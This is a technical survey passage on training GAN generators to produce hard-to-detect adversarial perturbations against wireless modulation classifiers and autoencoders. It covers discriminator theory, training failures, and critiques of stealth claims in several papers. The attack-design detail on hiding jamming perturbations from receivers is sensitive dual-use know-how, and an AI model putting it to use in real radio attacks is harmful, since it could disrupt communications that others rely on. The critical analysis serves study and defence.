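Papers differ on the signs and labels. Here natural samples have the label 1, perturbed samples have the label 0, and the generator minimises its loss. Bahramali and colleagues use the opposite labels in their training procedure and maximise an objective that includes a term $+\alpha\mathcal{R}$ based on the discriminator. They give no formula for $\mathcal{R}$, but with their labels it must increase as the discriminator's output falls, or the objective would reward perturbations that are easier to detect. Elsewhere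 in the paper they describe the output as the probability that a signal is Gaussian, which matches the convention used here.

### One round of training

In the radio attack by Bahramali and colleagues, one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker draws a batch of recorded signals, a batch of random vectors and a batch of Gaussian noise.
2. The generator turns each random vector into a perturbation. The attacker scales down any perturbation that exceeds the power limit, rotates it by a random phase to imitate the path to the receiver, and adds it to a signal.
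3. The attacker holds the generator fixed and updates the discriminator, raising the average of $\log D$ on natural samples plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on generated ones.
4. The attacker holds the discriminator fixed and updates the generator. The gradient of $J$ runs backwards through the discriminator and the target classifier to the perturbation, and from there into the generator's weights.

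The classifier's weights never change, but the attacker needs them, or those of a substitute, to compute the gradient in the last step.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, though its experiments used one. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and cause overfitting on a finite dataset.

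### Comparing whole signals or the perturbation alone

In AdvGAN the discriminator receives whole images, so $u=x+\delta$, and it compares them with clean images of the same class. Without that restriction, a perturbed 3 could pass as clean by looking like an 8. The discriminator could in principle learn to detect any trace that a detector could find in a single perturbed input. But clean signals differ from one another far more than a weak perturbation changes any of them, so the discriminator has to learn in fine detail what clean signals look like before it can recognise a perturbed one. The generator is not penalised for traces that the discriminator has not learned to detect.

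Because the discriminator compares whole signals, the perturbation is also exposed to anyone who knows the clean signal. A receiver that subtracts a known pilot is left with the perturbation plus channel noise, and this kind of training does not make that remainder look like noise.

Bahramali and colleagues give their discriminator only the perturbation, so $u=\delta$, and compare it with Gaussian noise. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because neither the signal nor the channel noise masks the perturbation. It also covers the case of the receiver with a pilot. But it doesn't hide the perturbation's power, because the mean and standard deviation of the reference noise are set to the averages of the generated perturbations, so the discriminator learns little about their strength. A receiver with an estimate of the expected noise level could still detect the extra power.

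This discriminator also cannot detect how the perturbation relates to the signal. Suppose a generator receives the signal as input, draws each perturbation value from a zero-mean normal distribution, and then sets its sign to match the signal's at that moment. If the signal's values are positive or negative with equal probability, independently of one another, the perturbation by itself is exactly Gaussian noise. But it always increases the signal's amplitude, which a detector that measures amplitude could pick up. A generator that receives only random numbers cannot match the signal's signs in this way, because its output is independent of the signal.

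### What the best discriminator measures

Let $p$ be the probability density of natural samples and $q$ the density of generated ones. The discriminator's training maximises

$$V(D)=\int \big[p(u)\log D(u)+q(u)\log(1-D(u))\big]\,du$$

If the discriminator can take any value at any point, each $u$ can be treated separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p/D=q/(1-D)$, and so

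$$D^*(u)=\frac{p(u)}{p(u)+q(u)}$$

The best discriminator therefore measures how common a sample is among natural samples relative to generated ones, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the local density balance. It outputs one half wherever a sample is equally common in both.

Goodfellow and colleagues then put $D^*$ back into $V$. Write $m=(p+q)/2$ for the average of the two densities, so that $D^*=p/2m$ and $1-D^*=q/2m$. The logarithm of each fraction splits into a comparison with $m$ and a $-\log 2$, and the result is

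$$V(D^*)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\int p\log\frac{p}{m}\,du+\tfrac12\int q\log\frac{q}{m}\,du$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2\approx0.69$, if they never overlap. A generator trained only on the discriminator loss, against the best discriminator, therefore reduces this divergence, which is 0 only when $q=p$.

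A small example shows the scale. Suppose that natural values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the perturbation moves the mean to 0.5. The ratio $q/p$ at a value $x$ is $e^{0.5x-0.125}$, so

$$D^*(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5x-0.125}}$$

| Value $x$ | Probability of "clean" |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.20 |

At $x=1$ the discriminator assigns "perturbed" only a slightly higher probability than "clean", because clean values of that size are common too. Calling every value above 0.25 perturbed gives a true positive rate of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 40%. If both kinds are equally frequent, this rule is right about 60% of the time, and no other test of a single value is more accurate. The divergence is about 0.03, or 4% of its maximum.

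That is the best accuracy for one value, and it rises quickly with more values. If the same shift affects 16 independent values, the best accuracy is 84%, and with 100 it is above 99%. A discriminator that receives a radio signal of 256 values therefore has a much easier task than one that receives a single value.

The proof assumes that training can change $q$ directly. In practice, training changes $q$ only indirectly, through a network's weights, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the convergence results do not apply in that case. The divergence explains the goal of the loss but guarantees nothing about a particular trained generator.

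### Why causing errors and hiding pull apart

If generated and natural samples had exactly the same distribution, every function, including the target classifier, would have the same average output on both. If a generator that receives only random numbers and is compared with noise hid its perturbation perfectly, the perturbation would be ordinary Gaussian noise and the attack would be an ordinary jammer of the same power. Szegedy and colleagues showed that random noise causes far fewer errors than a computed perturbation.

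The same conflict appears when the discriminator compares whole signals of one class. If a classifier mislabels 10% of clean QPSK signals and 50% of perturbed ones, a test that flags every mislabeled QPSK signal would catch half of the perturbed signals and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of both, the test would be right 70% of the time, and the best possible discriminator for QPSK signals must do at least as well. Any attack that raises the error rate leaves a difference of this sort. But a defender who doesn't know the true modulation can't apply the test, so the difference may be hard to exploit.

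With a stealth weight of $\alpha=0$, the generator is trained only to cause errors within the size limit. As $\alpha$ grows, it causes fewer errors but produces samples that the discriminator scores as more natural. If training converges, it reaches a point where any small change that lowers the error term raises the other weighted terms by at least as much. A value of $\alpha$ means little outside its own experiment, because its effect depends on the scale of each term. Bahramali and colleagues tried values of 50 and 500, which are unlikely to have the same effect in AdvGAN.

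The conflict need not appear at every setting. On MNIST, AdvGAN produced the chosen wrong label more often with the discriminator term than without it (98.3% against 91.1%). Xiao and colleagues suspect that realism helps against classifiers. But each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may have been large enough to meet both goals.

### A discriminator that is too strong

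Early in training, a generator's output is easy to recognise, so $D(u)$ is close to 0. The discriminator computes a raw score and converts it to a probability $D$ between 0 and 1. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to that raw score is $-D$. When the discriminator gives a sample a 1% chance of being natural, the slope is only $-0.01$, so the generator gets almost no guidance at the stage when its output most needs to improve.

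In ordinary image generation, learning stalls when the discriminator loss gives the generator almost no gradient. In an attack, the error term still has a gradient, so the generator can keep getting better at causing errors while the discriminator recognises everything it produces. Raising the stealth weight helps little if the gradient it multiplies is near zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues recommend that the generator minimise $-\log D(u)$ instead. This loss also rewards fooling the discriminator, but its slope with respect to the raw score is $-(1-D)$, which has a magnitude of 0.99 for the same sample.

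Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the choice of logarithm is not the only cause of the problem. A generator with 100 random inputs and 256 output values can only reach a thin subset of all possible outputs, much as a sheet of paper fills almost none of the room it is in. If natural samples also occupy a thin set and the two sets do not line up, a perfect discriminator exists. Its output is flat around nearly every sample, so it gives the generator no gradient there. The divergence is at its maximum however close the two sets are.

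They checked this on an image generator by freezing it after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in under 50 updates, even when the images looked good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in the best case. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the discriminator's output changes steeply between the two distributions but is nearly flat around the generated samples.

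If the discriminator compares perturbations with Gaussian noise, a perfect discriminator still exists, because true noise practically never falls into the generator's thin set. However, the theorem about flat gradients does not apply, because Gaussian noise is not thin.

The $-\log D$ loss has problems of its own. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, against the best discriminator, its gradient is that of

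$$\int q\log\frac{q}{p}\,du-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

The minus sign means that part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. In their experiments, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

One suggestion is to add random noise to everything the discriminator receives, so that the two distributions overlap. A radio attacker who compares whole received signals doesn't need to take this extra step, since clean and perturbed signals both already contain channel noise. The noise doesn't make the comparison less realistic either, because the receiver never gets a perturbation without noise.

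### A discriminator that is too weak

Gradients from a weak discriminator may not help the generator. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that a suboptimal discriminator gives only a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The generator may therefore reduce this bound without reducing the true divergence.

If the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, the attacker can't tell from that alone whether the perturbations are well hidden or the discriminator is poor. Bahramali and colleagues used a discriminator with one hidden layer of 50 units. On the system where they tested stealth, its learning rate was a tenth of the generator's. A small discriminator that learns slowly makes training more stable, but its failure to detect a perturbation is weaker evidence that other detectors would fail too.

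### A generator that repeats itself

Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may map many random inputs to the same output. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so a single plausible pattern can pass however often it recurs. After later updates train the discriminator to detect that pattern, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle can repeat.

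The $-\log D$ loss encourages this collapse. The integral in its gradient is large when the generator produces samples that would be rare in nature, but small when the generator leaves out natural samples. *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports the same collapse in a GAN meant to defend a radio classifier, and uses several generators to avoid it.

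The discriminator loss alone does not ensure that the perturbations vary. Repetition is a bigger problem for a radio attacker than for someone generating pictures, because a receiver can use pilots to remove a repeated perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that rewards distance between consecutive perturbations.

### Least-squares and Wasserstein losses

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN with a least-squares loss because it had given better results and more stable training elsewhere. The discriminator minimises $\mathbb{E}(D(\text{natural})-1)^2+\mathbb{E}\,D(u)^2$, and the generator minimises $\mathbb{E}(D(u)-1)^2$. The discriminator's optimal output at each point is again $p/(p+q)$, but the slope of the generator's loss is different. It grows with the distance between $D(u)$ and 1, so a confident rejection produces a strong correction. If the discriminator's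 output is flat around the sample, however, this loss gives the generator no gradient either.

The Wasserstein loss replaces the divergence with a distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move samples from $q$ to turn them into samples from $p$. A network called a critic estimates it as

$$W(p,q)=\sup_{f}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}f-\mathbb{E}_{q}f\big)$$

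where $f$ ranges over functions whose slope is nowhere greater than 1. The generator then tries to raise the critic's average score on its own samples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with two single-point distributions, at 0 and at $t$. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $t$ other than 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the points. Their Wasserstein distance is $t$, which shrinks steadily as the points approach each other. In the example with normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance equals the shift, 0.5.

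The critic's slope must stay below 1, which is hard to enforce. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) clips every weight to a fixed range, but calls this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can bring back vanishing gradients. Later versions penalise the critic's gradient instead. Neither method stops a generator from producing the same outputs repeatedly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes.

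A more serious drawback for an attacker is that the Wasserstein distance measures closeness, not detectability. Points at 0 and 0.001 are very close, but an accurate enough instrument can tell them apart every time. When the critic compares whole signals, the distance can't exceed the average length of the perturbation, because subtracting each signal's perturbation recovers the clean signals. The size limit already controls that length, so a small Wasserstein distance may show only that the perturbation is weak. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is harder to train with but closer to a measure of detectability.

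### Adding information about the channel

The channel changes a radio perturbation on its way to the receiver, so a discriminator applied before transmission doesn't evaluate the signal that the receiver gets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* assumes that the attacker knows the channel's statistical distribution but not its current state. In each training step, the method draws a random channel, applies it to the perturbation, and passes the result to two discriminators whose losses are weighted separately in the objective.

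One discriminator compares the received perturbation with Gaussian noise, which is the usual stealth term. The other compares it with a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient as if there were no channel. Fooling this second discriminator makes the attack more effective, not better hidden. Because gradient-based perturbations do not look like noise, the two goals partly conflict, and the balance between them depends on how the loss weights each discriminator.

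*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who can estimate the current channel. The target is a wireless autoencoder, in which trained networks encode the message at the transmitter and decode it at the receiver. Both the generator and the discriminator take the channel estimate as an extra input, along with the settings the attacker's antennas use to aim the beam. The discriminator compares whole received signals, clean and attacked, under the same channel conditions. A mismatch between channels therefore can't reveal the attack during training, and the generator can adapt each perturbation to the channel it will pass through.

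The generator loss in Jiang and colleagues' paper contains only the discriminator term, with nothing that rewards decoding errors. Minimising it as written would lead the generator to transmit nothing. Their generator normalises its output, which seems to prevent this, so minimising the loss would instead produce the least conspicuous perturbation of a given strength. They report decoding errors, so either that strength is enough to cause them or their program includes a term that the formula omits.

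### A penalty written by hand

An attacker who knows which feature might give a perturbation away can penalise that feature directly and do without a discriminator. The best-developed radio example protects a transmitter from an eavesdropper. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a network that alters the transmitter's own signal before sending it. The eavesdropper should misclassify the modulation, but the intended receiver should still decode the message. Their objective has three terms, with weights that add up to 1:

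- The evasion term is $-\log(1-p_s)$, where $p_s$ is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation. With too much weight on it, the signal degenerates towards noise.
- The communication term multiplies the receiver's bit error rate by the distance between the original and altered symbols. The bit error rate has no usable gradient, so the distance supplies the direction of each update and the error rate its size.
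- The power term is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's. With too much weight on it, the network returns the original signal.

The resulting perturbations still had power outside the signal's main frequency band, where an eavesdropper could notice it or filter it out. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) replaced the power term with a spectral deception loss. This loss penalises the difference between the frequency content of the original signal and that of the perturbation, both computed with Fourier transforms. This pushes the perturbation into the frequencies the signal already occupies.

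Measuring the difference by mean squared error improved only slightly on the old power term. The Huber loss, which squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, kept the perturbation much better within the band. But with weights of 0.5 for evasion, 0.2 for communication and 0.3 for the spectrum, the Huber loss caused far more bit errors at the intended receiver than mean squared error did. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 reduced the bit errors but made evasion worse. The shape of the spectrum hardly changed, even though the spectrum's weight had fallen by two thirds.

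DelVecchio and colleagues judged the spectra mainly by eye and left tests against a trained detector to future work. The penalty does not directly address peak power or the classifier's uncertainty, both of which detectors use.

A hand-written penalty suits an attacker who expects a particular test, such as a filter or a check on out-of-band power. It needs no second network, so there is no discriminator to become too strong, and its formula shows exactly what it matches. A learned penalty is better when the attacker has plenty of natural samples but does not know which features a detector will use, or when the telltale features are combinations that nobody would think to write down. It covers only what the discriminator learns, which may be much less than another detector can find. An attacker can easily use both by adding a spectral term to the same objective as the discriminator loss,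 though this requires setting one more weight.

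## Discriminator-trained perturbations of radio signals

Attackers who train a generator against a discriminator on radio signals must choose what the discriminator compares and how to check afterwards that the perturbations are hidden. To check this, Bahramali and colleagues measured how well their discriminator could tell perturbations from noise. In *Multi-Objective GAN-Based Adversarial Attack Technique for Modulation Classifiers*, Freitas de Araujo-Filho, Kaddoum and colleagues (2022) relied on the perturbation's power and on plots of the waveform. The table lists these two attacks and two later ones, all run in simulation.

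| Attack | Target | What the discriminator compares | Measure of stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahramali and colleagues | Wireless autoencoder | The perturbation alone with Gaussian noise | The discriminator's F1 score |
| Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues | Modulation classifier | Clean with perturbed signals | Power relative to the noise; plotted waveforms |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* | Modulation classifier | The received perturbation with Gaussian noise and with a perturbation computed for no channel | An F1 score set as a training target |
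| Jiang and colleagues | Wireless autoencoder with four receivers | Clean with attacked received signals | Euclidean distance between the two |

### Imitating Gaussian noise

Bahramali and colleagues attacked a modulation classifier, a wireless autoencoder, and a receiver for OFDM, the technique used in Wi-Fi and 4G to spread data over many narrow frequency bands. They tested stealth only on the autoencoder. Its transmitter encodes a four-bit message as seven symbols, which reach the receiver as 14 numbers, and a decoder network predicts which of the 16 possible messages was sent. The block error rate is the share of messages decoded incorrectly.

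The discriminator, a small network with 50 hidden units, received either a perturbation or a sample of Gaussian noise, each 14 numbers long. The perturbation had a quarter of the signal's power (a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −6 dB). Bahramali and colleagues tried three stealth weights and measured the discriminator's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.

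| Stealth weight | Discriminator's F1 score | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Full |
| 50 | 0.61 | Slightly lower |
| 500 | 0.53 | Much lower, but still harmful to the autoencoder |

The paper concludes that the attack can be highly undetectable with only a small loss of strength, but no single setting achieved both. The loss was small when the score was 0.61, but at 0.53 the paper describes the attack as "much worse".

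Bahramali and colleagues report the same three scores in their preprint and in the version published at the CCS security conference in 2021. In the preprint, they add that the score hardly changed with the amount of channel noise, which is unsurprising because the discriminator receives the perturbation without that noise. They call the cap on the perturbation's power simply a power constraint in the preprint, but also present it as an undetectability constraint in the CCS version. They do not test in either version whether a receiver would notice the extra power, which exceeded the noise power at more than half of the noise levels they tried.

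They also write that the method carries over easily to other systems because the discriminator does not depend on the target. The training procedure may carry over, but the low scores probably won't. A modulation classifier receives 256 numbers instead of 14, and a discriminator can detect a small flaw more easily when it recurs in more numbers. For example, if the mean of each number is off by half a standard deviation and the numbers are independent, the best possible accuracy is 83% with 14 numbers and above 99.9% with 256.

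The power limit may make the perturbations easier to detect. As printed, the training procedure gives the discriminator the generator's raw output, but the attacker scales down any output that exceeds the limit before transmitting it. All scaled perturbations have exactly the same length, while the length of Gaussian noise varies from sample to sample. The squared length of 14 independent noise values has a standard deviation of 38% of its mean. With 256 values this falls to about 9%, so the difference would be harder to detect. A receiver could check for it by subtracting a known pilot on a quiet channel. Training would not have corrected this flaw if the discriminator never received scaled perturbations.

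Apart from stealth, the generator was not much stronger than a single fixed universal perturbation. It caused more errors than the fixed pattern on the autoencoder, slightly more on the OFDM receiver and about as many on the modulation classifier. Its main advantage is that its perturbations vary, which makes them harder to estimate and subtract. When Bahramali and colleagues trained it against substitutes for the target networks, it caused only slightly fewer errors on the real ones. This approach assumes that the attacker has training data from the same distribution as the target's. Training took less than a minute for each system.

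### F1 scores and accuracy

Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are perturbed, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose half of the samples are perturbed and half are noise. With a true positive rate of $t$ and a false positive rate of $f$, the score and the accuracy are

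$$F_1=\frac{2t}{1+t+f},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

Bahramali and colleagues treat an F1 score of 0.5 as perfect stealth because random guessing would achieve it. A guesser who flags half of the samples does score 0.5, but one who flags every sample scores 0.67, which is higher than the 0.61 in the experiment, despite being right only 50% of the time. The table shows how loosely F1 and accuracy are connected.

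| Discriminator | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Flags half of the samples at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Flags a tenth of the samples at random | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Flags 78% of the samples at random | 78% | 78% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Flags some perturbations and no noise | 44% | 0% | 72% | 0.61 |
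| Flags 56% of the samples at random | 56% | 56% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Flags fewer perturbations and no noise | 36% | 0% | 68% | 0.53 |

Scores of 0.61 and 0.53 are therefore compatible with a discriminator that has learned nothing or one that is right about 70% of the time. The difference is large for a defender. A discriminator that catches 44% of perturbations and never raises a false alarm will expose a constant jammer within five messages about 94% of the time, assuming its misses are independent, whereas one that flags 78% of all samples, perturbed or not, is useless. Bahramali and colleagues do not report the detection and false-alarm rates, or the proportion of perturbed samples in the test, so readers cannot tell which case is closer.

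In any case, the discriminator loss made the perturbations much harder for this small network to recognise. With equal numbers of both kinds of sample, a score of 0.99 corresponds to an accuracy of about 99%, and a score of 0.61 to at most 72%.

### Comparing clean and perturbed signals

Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues consider an attacker who has placed malware inside a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its signal processing in software. The malware intercepts each signal after the receiver has digitised it, adds a perturbation generated from random numbers, and passes the sum to the modulation classifier. It never transmits anything over the air, so no channel distorts the perturbation. It can also send signals to the classifier and observe the resulting decisions, which a remote attacker cannot do.

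Their discriminator is a Wasserstein critic that compares clean signals with perturbed ones. The generator's stealth loss $L_1$ is the critic's score on perturbed signals with a minus sign in front, and its error loss $L_2$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's decision and the true label. Instead of choosing a stealth weight by hand, they let training adjust the balance:

$$L=\frac{L_1}{2\sigma_1^2}+\frac{L_2}{2\sigma_2^2}+\log(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$$

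Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are parameters trained along with the generator's weights. For a fixed positive loss, the best value of $\sigma^2$ equals the loss. Each loss is then divided by twice its current value, so neither dominates merely because its units are larger. The logarithm prevents training from shrinking both fractions toward zero by making $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ very large.

The printed formula cannot be quite what Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues ran. Cross-entropy is small when the classifier is right, so a generator that minimises it learns to make the classifier more accurate. Adding a minus sign would not be enough to fix this, because the error loss would then be negative and $L$ could fall without limit as $\sigma_2$ shrinks. $L_1$ may cause the same problem, since the critic's score can have either sign. The malware also observes only the classifier's final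 decision, which provides no gradient because most tiny changes to the signal leave it the same. Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues do not explain how they trained a generator through it. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy, so their program must differ from the description.

They tested it on RML2016.10a and measured the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power. In decibels, it equals the perturbation-to-signal ratio plus the signal-to-noise ratio. They call a perturbation imperceptible if its PNR is below 0 dB. At exactly 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the noise, they report these results:

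| Signal-to-noise ratio | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Reduction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 37% |
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 56% |
| −10 dB | 10 dB | 7% |

The middle column, which follows from the definitions, shows that the perturbation was as strong as the signal itself where the reduction was largest, and ten times as strong on the noisiest signals. It counts as imperceptible only because the noise was equally strong. The reduction at −10 dB was small because the classifier was right only about 22% of the time even without an attack. Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues add that a classifier's decisions are of little use for training a generator when most of them are wrong.

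At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the attack reduced accuracy more than Gaussian jamming and two earlier adversarial attacks did. The generator needed 0.7 milliseconds per perturbation, while the earlier attacks needed 234 milliseconds and about 20 seconds. But the method that took 20 seconds produces a universal perturbation, which an attacker can compute once and add to every later signal. Bahramali and colleagues give no time per signal for attacks of this kind.

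The evidence for stealth is weak. Besides the power ratio, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues plotted an 8-PSK signal before and after the attack and found that its amplitude, frequency and phase had changed little, as they also observed for the other modulations. They did not run a detector, and a statistical test can detect differences that a person cannot see in a plotted waveform.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System*, use nearly the same design against a wireless autoencoder on a high-speed railway. Their critic compares the received signal $r$ with the same signal plus a perturbation $\delta$, which the generator computes from a short vector of random numbers. The generator minimises

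$$-\lambda\,D(r+\delta)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(r+\delta)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy between the decoder's output and the true message. Its minus sign means that this objective does reward decoding errors, and the fixed weight $\lambda$ avoids the problem with trained sigmas. Chen and colleagues report that their attack caused a higher block error rate than the benchmark attacks over three simulated channels: one with only noise, one with fading, and a railway channel in which a steady direct path accompanies the reflections.

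The design does not fully support their claims. They describe the attack as needing no information about the target, but the objective contains the decoder's output, so the attacker needs the decoder or a substitute during training. In their model, the railway channel acts only on the legitimate signal, so the perturbation reaches the receiver exactly as the generator produced it.

### A second discriminator for the channel

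*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* includes a channel between the attacker and the receiver. The attacker's only knowledge of the channel is channel distribution information (CDI). The system has a noise discriminator and a second discriminator that compares the received perturbation with a gradient-based perturbation computed without a channel. The experiments used RML2016.10a at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB.

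For comparison, the paper uses a method by Kim and colleagues to adapt gradient-based perturbations and the generator of Bahramali and colleagues to the channel. The method simulates a sample of channels, computes a suitable perturbation for each, and keeps the direction they have most in common. The two adapted attacks gave similar results. The channel-aware generator reduced the classifier's accuracy to the same level with about half the received power (3 dB less), probably because it trained on a new random channel for every batch, while Kim and colleagues' method compresses a limited sample into one pattern.

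The target was for both discriminators to have an F1 score of 0.5 by the end of training. The noise discriminator had a weight of 1 in the generator's objective, and the other discriminator had a weight of 50. The paper gives no separate measurement of stealth and no results for different stealth weights.

A score of 0.5 on both comparisons also probably does not mean good hiding, since gradient-based perturbations do not look like noise. Suppose the best possible test could always tell gradient-based perturbations from noise. A received perturbation then cannot resemble both. With equal numbers of each kind of sample, the accuracies of the best tests for the two comparisons must add up to at least 150%, by the triangle inequality for distances between distributions. At least one of these tests is therefore right at least 75% of the time. An F1 score of 0.5 implies an accuracy of at most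 67%, so at least one discriminator must have been weaker than the best possible test. The discriminators' learning rate, a thousandth of the generator's, may be part of the reason.

Fading can also make a perturbation look like noise, even without training. Rayleigh fading, the usual model for a signal that arrives by many reflected paths, multiplies the signal by a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are drawn at random from a normal distribution. If each sample had its own independent draw, a perturbation of constant amplitude would arrive as exact Gaussian noise, which would hide it perfectly but destroy the structure that misleads the classifier. A single draw for the whole signal would preserve that structure and change only the strength and phase. The paper describes the fading as slow, which suggests one draw per signal, but then gives each sample a separate coefficient.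 A low score from the noise discriminator would be much weaker evidence that training disguised the perturbation if fading was partly responsible.

### Several attackers and a known channel

Jiang and colleagues simulated a larger system in July 2026. A transmitter sends four-bit messages to four receivers, and four attackers, each with 16 antennas, aim beams at different receivers. Because the beams leak, each receiver also picks up some power from the three attackers aiming elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues worry that the accumulated leakage could reveal the attack.

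They therefore trained a separate network to set each attacker's transmit power from the receivers' positions. Each receiver has a ratio, the power of the perturbation aimed at it divided by the leakage plus the noise, and the network learns to approximate the power levels that maximise the product of the four ratios. This discourages leakage, but it also favours a strong perturbation at each target, which does not help hide it.

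A GAN produces the perturbations, taking the attacker's channel estimate as input. Jiang and colleagues compared the whole system with five other attacks. One of these, also a GAN that takes channel information as input, uses a low-pass filter to remove high frequencies from its perturbations. Jiang and colleagues' system had the highest success rate for every attacker, and its success varied least as the channels changed. Its attacked signals were also the closest to the clean ones in Euclidean distance.

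Jiang and colleagues call their attacks undetectable in their title, but they did not test a detector. Euclidean distance measures only how large the change is. Suppose one attacker adds a constant offset to every sample, and another adds Gaussian noise with the same Euclidean norm. Both signals are equally far from the clean one, but a receiver that averages its samples could spot the offset at once. A receiver also can't measure this distance for an unknown message, because it has no clean copy to compare.

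They also ran the two parts of the system separately. Power control alone had a higher success rate than the GAN alone, but also a larger distance from the clean signal, as expected from an objective that rewards strong perturbations. The GAN alone produced smaller distances than the full system, but fewer successful attacks. The GAN thus seems mostly to keep the perturbed signal close to the clean one.

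That would fit the printed generator loss, which has no term for decoding errors. But the discriminator's design suggests that the program may have used the message labels. The discriminator has 16 outputs, one for each possible message, although the loss needs only a single probability. The success rate doesn't settle the question, because it counts every message that the decoder gets wrong under attack, including any it would have got wrong without the attack.

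The attackers also know a great deal. They transmit in sync with the legitimate sender, and a central controller has the receivers' positions, estimates of the attack channels and the noise level while it prepares the power control. Jiang and colleagues present this as a worst-case analysis, which is reasonable for judging how vulnerable the receivers are but gives little indication of how often a real attacker could do the same.

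### When the attacker misjudges the channel

A channel can ruin a perturbation just by shifting its phase. Near a given signal, a classifier's loss is roughly linear in the perturbation. A half-cycle shift reverses the perturbation's sign, so a perturbation that would have raised the loss lowers it by about the same amount. Bahramali and colleagues train with random phase shifts for this reason, but their channel does not fade or weaken the perturbation.

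In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal, who also developed the channel-aware GAN, examined what happens when the attacker misjudges the strength of the channel. They tested gradient-based perturbations adapted with Kim and colleagues' method, without a discriminator, but the problem they found concerns power and so affects any attack sent over the air.

They compared two attackers in simulation. One knows the exact channel at every moment and can adjust its transmit power to compensate. The other knows the statistics of the fading but has to guess how quickly the signal weakens with distance. It assumed a distance of 10 units and a path-loss exponent of 2.7, meaning that the signal weakens in proportion to the distance raised to the power 2.7. The target was a perturbation as strong as the noise at the receiver.

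| Actual distance | Transmit power needed | Transmit power used by the guessing attacker | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB | 28 dB too strong |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB | 11 dB too strong |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB | None |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB | 22 dB too weak |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB | 26 dB too weak |

At ten times the assumed distance, the perturbation arrived about 400 times too weak and did not fool the classifier. At a tenth of the assumed distance, it arrived about 600 times too strong and caused errors but, as Sinha and Soysal point out, was also easier to detect. A wrong exponent had the same effect. If the true exponent was 6, the attacker needed 37 dB but again used only 4 dB.

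These errors are far larger than the 3 dB that the channel-aware GAN gained over competing attacks. That gain compares attacks at equal received power, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could get the received power right. The GAN's channel model includes path loss, but as a fixed quantity, so an attacker who trained the same generator for the wrong distance would probably have the same problem as the attacker in the table. The noise discriminator would help little if, like the one Bahramali and colleagues used, it compared the perturbation with noise of matching strength.

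Knowing the exact channel solves the power problem only if the attacker can transmit with enough power. At a distance of 100, the informed attacker needed 37 dB more transmit power than at a distance of 4, or about 5,000 times as much. The attacker also has to learn the state of its channel to the target's receiver. Receivers normally estimate channels from pilot signals, and the target has no reason to send the attacker its estimate of that channel.

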